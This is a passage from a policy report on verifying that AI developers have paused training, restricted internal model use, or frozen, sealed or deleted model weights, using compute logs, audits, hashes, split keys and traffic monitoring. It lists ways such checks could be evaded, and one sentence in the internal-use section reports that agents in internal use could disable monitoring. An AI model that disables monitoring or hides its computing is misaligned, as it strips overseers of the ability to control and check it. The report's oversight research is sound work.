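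Checking a halt requires evidence that the developer did no work beyond what its logs show. A log that ends on August 6, for example, is evidence of a stop only if the developer had no spare chips on which to continue. Inspectors would therefore have to account for all the chips' time, including time spent serving customers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that an auditor can reproduce a model's computations exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip. An exact match leaves less room for hidden work than an approximate one.

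Future chips could help account for the computing they do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that attach a receipt to every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts would give the total computing used to produce a set of weights.

It may be easier to prevent a large training run than to detect one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text would still pass through easily at one megabyte per second, but stealing a model's weights would take 23 days, and each training step of a similar model spread across groups would take about as long. A group could still train smaller models alone, and better methods of training across distant sites would make the limit less effective.

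The right check also depends on how much training the halt allows. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips run only inference and checking that permitted training stays within limits. The second check is probably harder, but a partial pause like OpenAI's, in which smaller training runs continued, would need it.

Most of this technology isn't ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around the chip features, network taps and power sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor or control inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments could verify rules for data centers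 within a few years if they made a serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that governments verifying a training pause today would probably have to switch data centers off and rely on inspectors and satellites.

### Internal use

Power meters are little help in checking whether a company has stopped using a model internally, because the model draws about the same power whether it answers a customer or an employee. The best evidence is in the company's own records.

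In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) say those records should list the user, time, chip type and hours used for each job. For inference, the company would also log the model and the amount of text, and for internal inference, any research jobs the model started. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. If a company had promised to stop using a model on August 7, the auditor could look for later entries with that model's name.

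Checking the log works only if every server writes to it and every model is named correctly. An auditor could compare hashes of the weights on each server with the hash of the restricted model, but a fine-tuned copy would have a different hash. The company also decides how to label each job, including what counts as safety research. Records can be incomplete even if staff are honest. OpenAI has found that agents in internal use could disable monitoring.

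Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors need to account for all of a company's computing, even if the rule restricts only internal use. Otherwise the company could run the model on chips the auditors don't know about. It might also do its research through the public product, so the auditors would have to check external use too.

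Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company had good reason to cheat. If that means 6 percent of 50,000 chips, the error would be 3,000 chips. At ten agents per chip, those chips could run 30,000 agents, three times as many as in the earlier example. An audit could therefore confirm that a company had greatly reduced its internal use, but might miss a small team running many agents.

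Auditors also need enough access to verify a stop. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance and places some recent assessments at the lowest. At the highest level, auditors would have continuous access, logs that reveal tampering and the right to make unannounced inspections. Staff could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing.

Employees may be the most useful source for now, because they know which models their colleagues use. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple and well established. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A project with 30 researchers would be easier to keep secret than a training run that needed hundreds of engineers and technicians.

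### Weights

If a developer keeps its weights, outside testers can check their security by trying to break into its systems, but they learn only about the systems they test. To check that weights are frozen, an inspector can record a hash of them and compare it with a hash taken later. If the two match, that copy has not changed, though the developer could be training another one.

An inspector can also witness the deletion of a copy. The developer would first show that it was deleting the right file by matching the file's hash to one that auditors recorded when they tested the model. The inspector would then watch engineers overwrite or shred the drive. Physical deletion is harder to check in a cloud, where software spreads data over many machines. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing AI systems' memories rather than their weights, calls such deletion "nearly impossible to verify" and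 destroys the encryption key instead. Nobody seems to have published a test of witnessed deletion for a large model.

An inspector could not prove that no other copy of the model weights exists. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Even if a search of every drive the company declared found nothing, there could be a copy on a drive it didn't declare.

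Evidence that no hidden copy of the weights exists is stronger if monitoring began before training, because monitoring that starts after an alarm cannot reveal copies made earlier. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside one closely watched data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic entering or leaving such a center. If the records were complete and showed no transfer large enough to contain the weights, and guards had controlled the drives people carried out, a hidden copy elsewhere would be unlikely.

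Inspectors could keep checking on model weights held in sealed storage. In the arrangement described earlier, any three of five key holders can unlock the weights. Before the weights were sealed, witnesses would run the model briefly to confirm its identity. Secure hardware would then create and split the key, so that the developer never had all of it. Inspectors could later confirm that the encrypted file was unchanged, and each key holder could report whether anyone had asked for its share.

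Split keys would also make deletion more credible. If all five holders agreed to destroy their shares but two secretly kept theirs, the sealed weights would still be unrecoverable. However, the developer could still have a copy made before the weights were sealed.

| Act | Best available evidence | Who could collect it | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or withdrawing a release | Attempts to use the model; customer records | Anyone for public products; regulators for private access | The model may be available under another name or to undisclosed partners |
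| Not starting or stopping a training run | A chip register, power measurements and partly recomputed logs, used together | Inspectors with access to the data centers | The run may continue on chips outside the register, or as work that looks like inference |
| Restricting internal use | Logs covering all computing, and interviews with staff | Auditors; whistleblowers | The company may mislabel jobs or leave some out |
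| Securing weights | Attempted break-ins and a record of all copies | Security firms or government agencies | An unrecorded copy may have weaker protection |
| Freezing weights | Matching hashes from different dates | Auditors | The developer may be training another copy |
| Deleting weights | Witnessed destruction of drives or keys, and traffic records from before training began | Inspectors | Another copy may exist |
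| Sealing weights | An unchanged encrypted file and reports from the key holders | Inspectors and the key holders | The developer may have kept an unsealed copy |
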